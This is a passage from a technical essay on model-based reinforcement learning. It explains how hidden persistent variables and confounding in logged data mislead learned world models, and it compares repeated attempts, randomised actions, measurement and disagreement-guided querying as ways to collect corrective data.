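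So mixing in exploration doesn't necessarily help. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proposes a loop that pools all the data collected, with half of each new batch coming from an exploration distribution and half from the current policy. The loop is guaranteed to produce a good policy even if no available model is exactly right, but only if some model has a low error on the data. No model that ignores the lock has a low error at the fixed gate. On first pushes, such a model's average distance from the actual gate's behaviour is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, whatever probability it predicts. If half of the pushes in the data were exploratory single pushes and half came from the five-push policy, the success rate would be 1/3. The gate's value under the model would then be 0.74, and the agent that has to choose at the start would never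 stop choosing the gate.

The deployed episodes contain the evidence, because no push succeeds after a failure. A model that takes the number of earlier failures as an input could learn this quickly. If it starts with a uniform prior on the success rate of pushes after a failure, its estimate is $1/(k+2)$ once $k$ of them have failed. After seven such pushes, the estimate is 1/9, low enough for the agent to leave after one failure. Two locked gates supply eight such pushes, and four deployments include two locked gates on average. Two gates are a small sample, and a careful engineer would want perhaps twenty, which is still far fewer than 11,000.

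### What to collect

It is usually better to decide what is in doubt and collect data about that. The main options correct different errors.

| New data | What they can correct | What they leave open | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same log | Errors from a small sample | Persistent hidden variables and confounding | Cheap, but may be useless |
| Repeated attempts within an episode | Mistaking a persistent variable for fresh noise | Confounding | Repeating a failed action may do harm |
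| Randomised actions | Confounding, and gaps where nobody tried an action | Persistence, if each episode has one attempt | Some people or machines get the worse action |
| A measurement of the hidden variable | Both errors, for that variable | Any other hidden variable | Someone has to know what to measure |

Repeated attempts are the natural choice at the gate. The ten two-push episodes that are nearly enough to tell the gates apart would lose about 2 units of reward in total compared with the safe route, if only the first opening in an episode earns reward. Waiting for the pooled model's conclusion to change would lose about 2,700. Repeating an action is much riskier when it is a drug dose that has already failed once.

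Randomised actions address a different problem, in which a hidden variable influenced the logged actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a simple example. A demonstrator sees a coin that the log omits, and takes action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. In one environment the outcome matches the action, and in another it matches the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The two environments produce identical logs, even though both actions occur in them. If someone takes action 1 without looking at the coin, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment but only half of the time in the second. After ten such trials, the chance that the second environment would still look like the first is about 1 in 1,000.

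The two forests with the same log are harder to tell apart because the outcomes vary in both. Twenty blind hugs would identify the forest with about a 2% chance of error. If half the bears are grizzlies, the experiment earns about 7 units less reward than staying at home, and ten of the hugs go badly. In medicine, such an experiment would need a proper trial. Randomising single pushes at the fixed gate would achieve nothing, because the lock never influenced who pushed.

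Random actions can also fail to reach the situations that matter. In an experiment from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a learner had to identify a hidden rule from a list of candidates. Choosing actions to eliminate candidates took 11.2 transitions on average, compared with 14.7 for passive observation. Passive observation never identified two of the five rules, because their effects appeared only at levels of debt that random actions rarely reached. The active method needs the right rule to be on the list.

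Measuring the hidden variable gives the most complete answer. An agent that could inspect every lock would push only at unlocked gates and take the safe route otherwise, earning 0.775 on average. If the agent must commit to a route at the start, inspection adds up to 0.175 per episode. If it can still take the safe route after a failed push, inspection adds at most 0.025 over pushing once and leaving after a failure, because a push also reveals whether the gate is locked and loses little reward. If the hidden variable is a confounder, measuring it helps only if the data also include each action under each value of the variable.

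### How much one observation is worth

Young puts numbers on the difference between more data and different data, using the noisier version of the coin problem with two tables. If a toss at table 1 contradicts the hidden bit $J$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the epistemic term starts at $\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. After $k$ tosses at table 1, it satisfies

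$$\frac{\log 2-h(\varepsilon)}{2}\,\rho^{2k}\;\le\;\mathrm{EU}_k\;\le\;\rho^{k},\qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the term starts at 0.368 nats and $\rho$ is 0.6. Ten tosses at table 1 reduce the term to at most 0.006 nats, while tosses at table 0 never reduce it.

Real logs may contain a few useful observations among many useless ones. Young shows that if a share $\eta$ of $n$ tosses comes from table 1, we can learn almost nothing about $J$ from the log unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. With 10,000 tosses, if one in 1,000 comes from table 1, the epistemic term falls to at most 0.018 nats. If only one in 100,000 does, the log will probably contain none, and the term will still average about 0.35 nats.

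For the gates, let $J$ indicate whether the log came from fixed or random gates. Single pushes are like tosses at table 0, and episodes with two pushes are like tosses at table 1. Each pair of matching results doubles the odds in favour of fixed gates, and a single mismatch rules them out. Even ten episodes with a second push among the 10,000 logged would probably be enough to determine whether the gates were fixed or random. Searching an existing log for such episodes is therefore worthwhile before collecting new ones.

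More data of the original kind can even increase the epistemic term. In another of Young's examples, it rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. The extra observations made the predictions under the two values of $J$ easier to tell apart without showing which value was right. The effect is small, but it means a rising estimate doesn't prove that the data collection went wrong.

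Young also gives an exact formula for the value of a new observation $Z$ when the data so far are $D$ and the outcome to predict is $Y_\star$:

$$I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y_\star,D).$$

The first term is the information $Z$ would give about the hidden variable, and the second is the information it would still give if we already knew the outcome. Suppose $J$ includes both the lock setting and the name of the person who installed the lock, and the two are unrelated. Recording the name gives a lot of information about $J$, but the terms cancel because the name doesn't help predict the push. If we chose observations only for their information about $J$, we could therefore waste all of them.

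### Why disagreement points elsewhere

Many methods collect data where an ensemble disagrees. This works well for finding places where the log has little data, but the log has plenty on the fixed gate. Suppose the log also covers 20 doors with 100 attempts at each, half of them successful. The members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.05 at each door and 0.005 at the gate. Distributing 1,000 queries in proportion to standard deviation would send about five to the gate.

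Disagreement can also be a poor guide to where a model will fail once the actions change, as in an experiment with randomised actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the disagreement among five models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions came from the task's own policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random.

In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained a driving policy in a highway simulator where each nearby car had a 50% chance of disappearing from the observation at every step. The policy learned partly from a teacher that could see everything, and relied on it more when an ensemble's members disagreed. But the members only had to predict the next incomplete observation, in which hidden cars appear as zeros, so they soon agreed. The teacher's influence fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000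 steps. The evidence is limited because each method had only three runs and the hidden cars changed at random at every step instead of staying hidden.

Haklidir suggests training the ensemble to predict the full state, including the hidden cars, but did not test this. It may not restore the disagreement, because with enough data all members would learn the same average position for a hidden car, just as they would all give the lock a 50% chance of being open. If they also predicted a variance, it would measure how uncertain a specific quantity, such as the car's position, remains after the observation. This is more useful than a variance for the next observation alone.

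A recent method for repairing models uses disagreement to decide what to ask people. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, start from the observation that people easily recognise impossible events, such as an agent passing through a wall. Their method generates pairs of imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. If the model gives the two transitions log-likelihoods $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, it treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

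$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_0-\ell_1)}},$$

and training adjusts the model to fit the answers. Starting states with more disagreement are more likely to be chosen for a query.

In the experiments, a program that knew the true transitions answered in place of people. With 1,600 answers, the accuracy of models of 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when disagreement guided the queries, and to 93.2% when the starting states were chosen uniformly. On a box-pushing puzzle, queries guided by disagreement improved a pretrained model, while uniform queries made it worse. But on two continuous control tasks, uniform queries did better than guided ones when each comparison involved two candidates. Answers also contain much less information than transitions, and training from scratch took about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

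Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test hidden variables, so we can only infer how *RENEW* would handle the fixed gate. It would probably generate few questions there, because the members' predictions agree. Those questions would not help much either, since each compares single transitions, and a gate that opens after one push is as believable as one that stays shut. A person would have to see several pushes to object that a locked gate had suddenly opened. The researchers do say that longer segments may be necessary where events depend on one another over a long time, but even with those, a Markov model could not learn to predict the result of a push from the results of earlier ones.

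A better way to choose where to collect repeated attempts is to check which plans depend on the noise being fresh at each step. The check needs only the existing model, and it simulates each plan twice, once in the usual way and once using the same random draw at every step of a rollout. For five pushes at the gate, the predicted value falls from 0.87 to 0.35, and the planner would switch to the safe route. For the raft, the predicted chance of staying within 10 metres falls from about 95% to about 31%, which would favour the anchor. If the planner's choice changes, a few repeated attempts are worth collecting, even where the ensemble agrees. If it stays the same, this kind of error probably doesn't matter for that decision. The check would miss the error in the bear example, where the prediction for a single hug is already wrong, so someone still has to find out how the people or programs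 that generated the log chose their actions.
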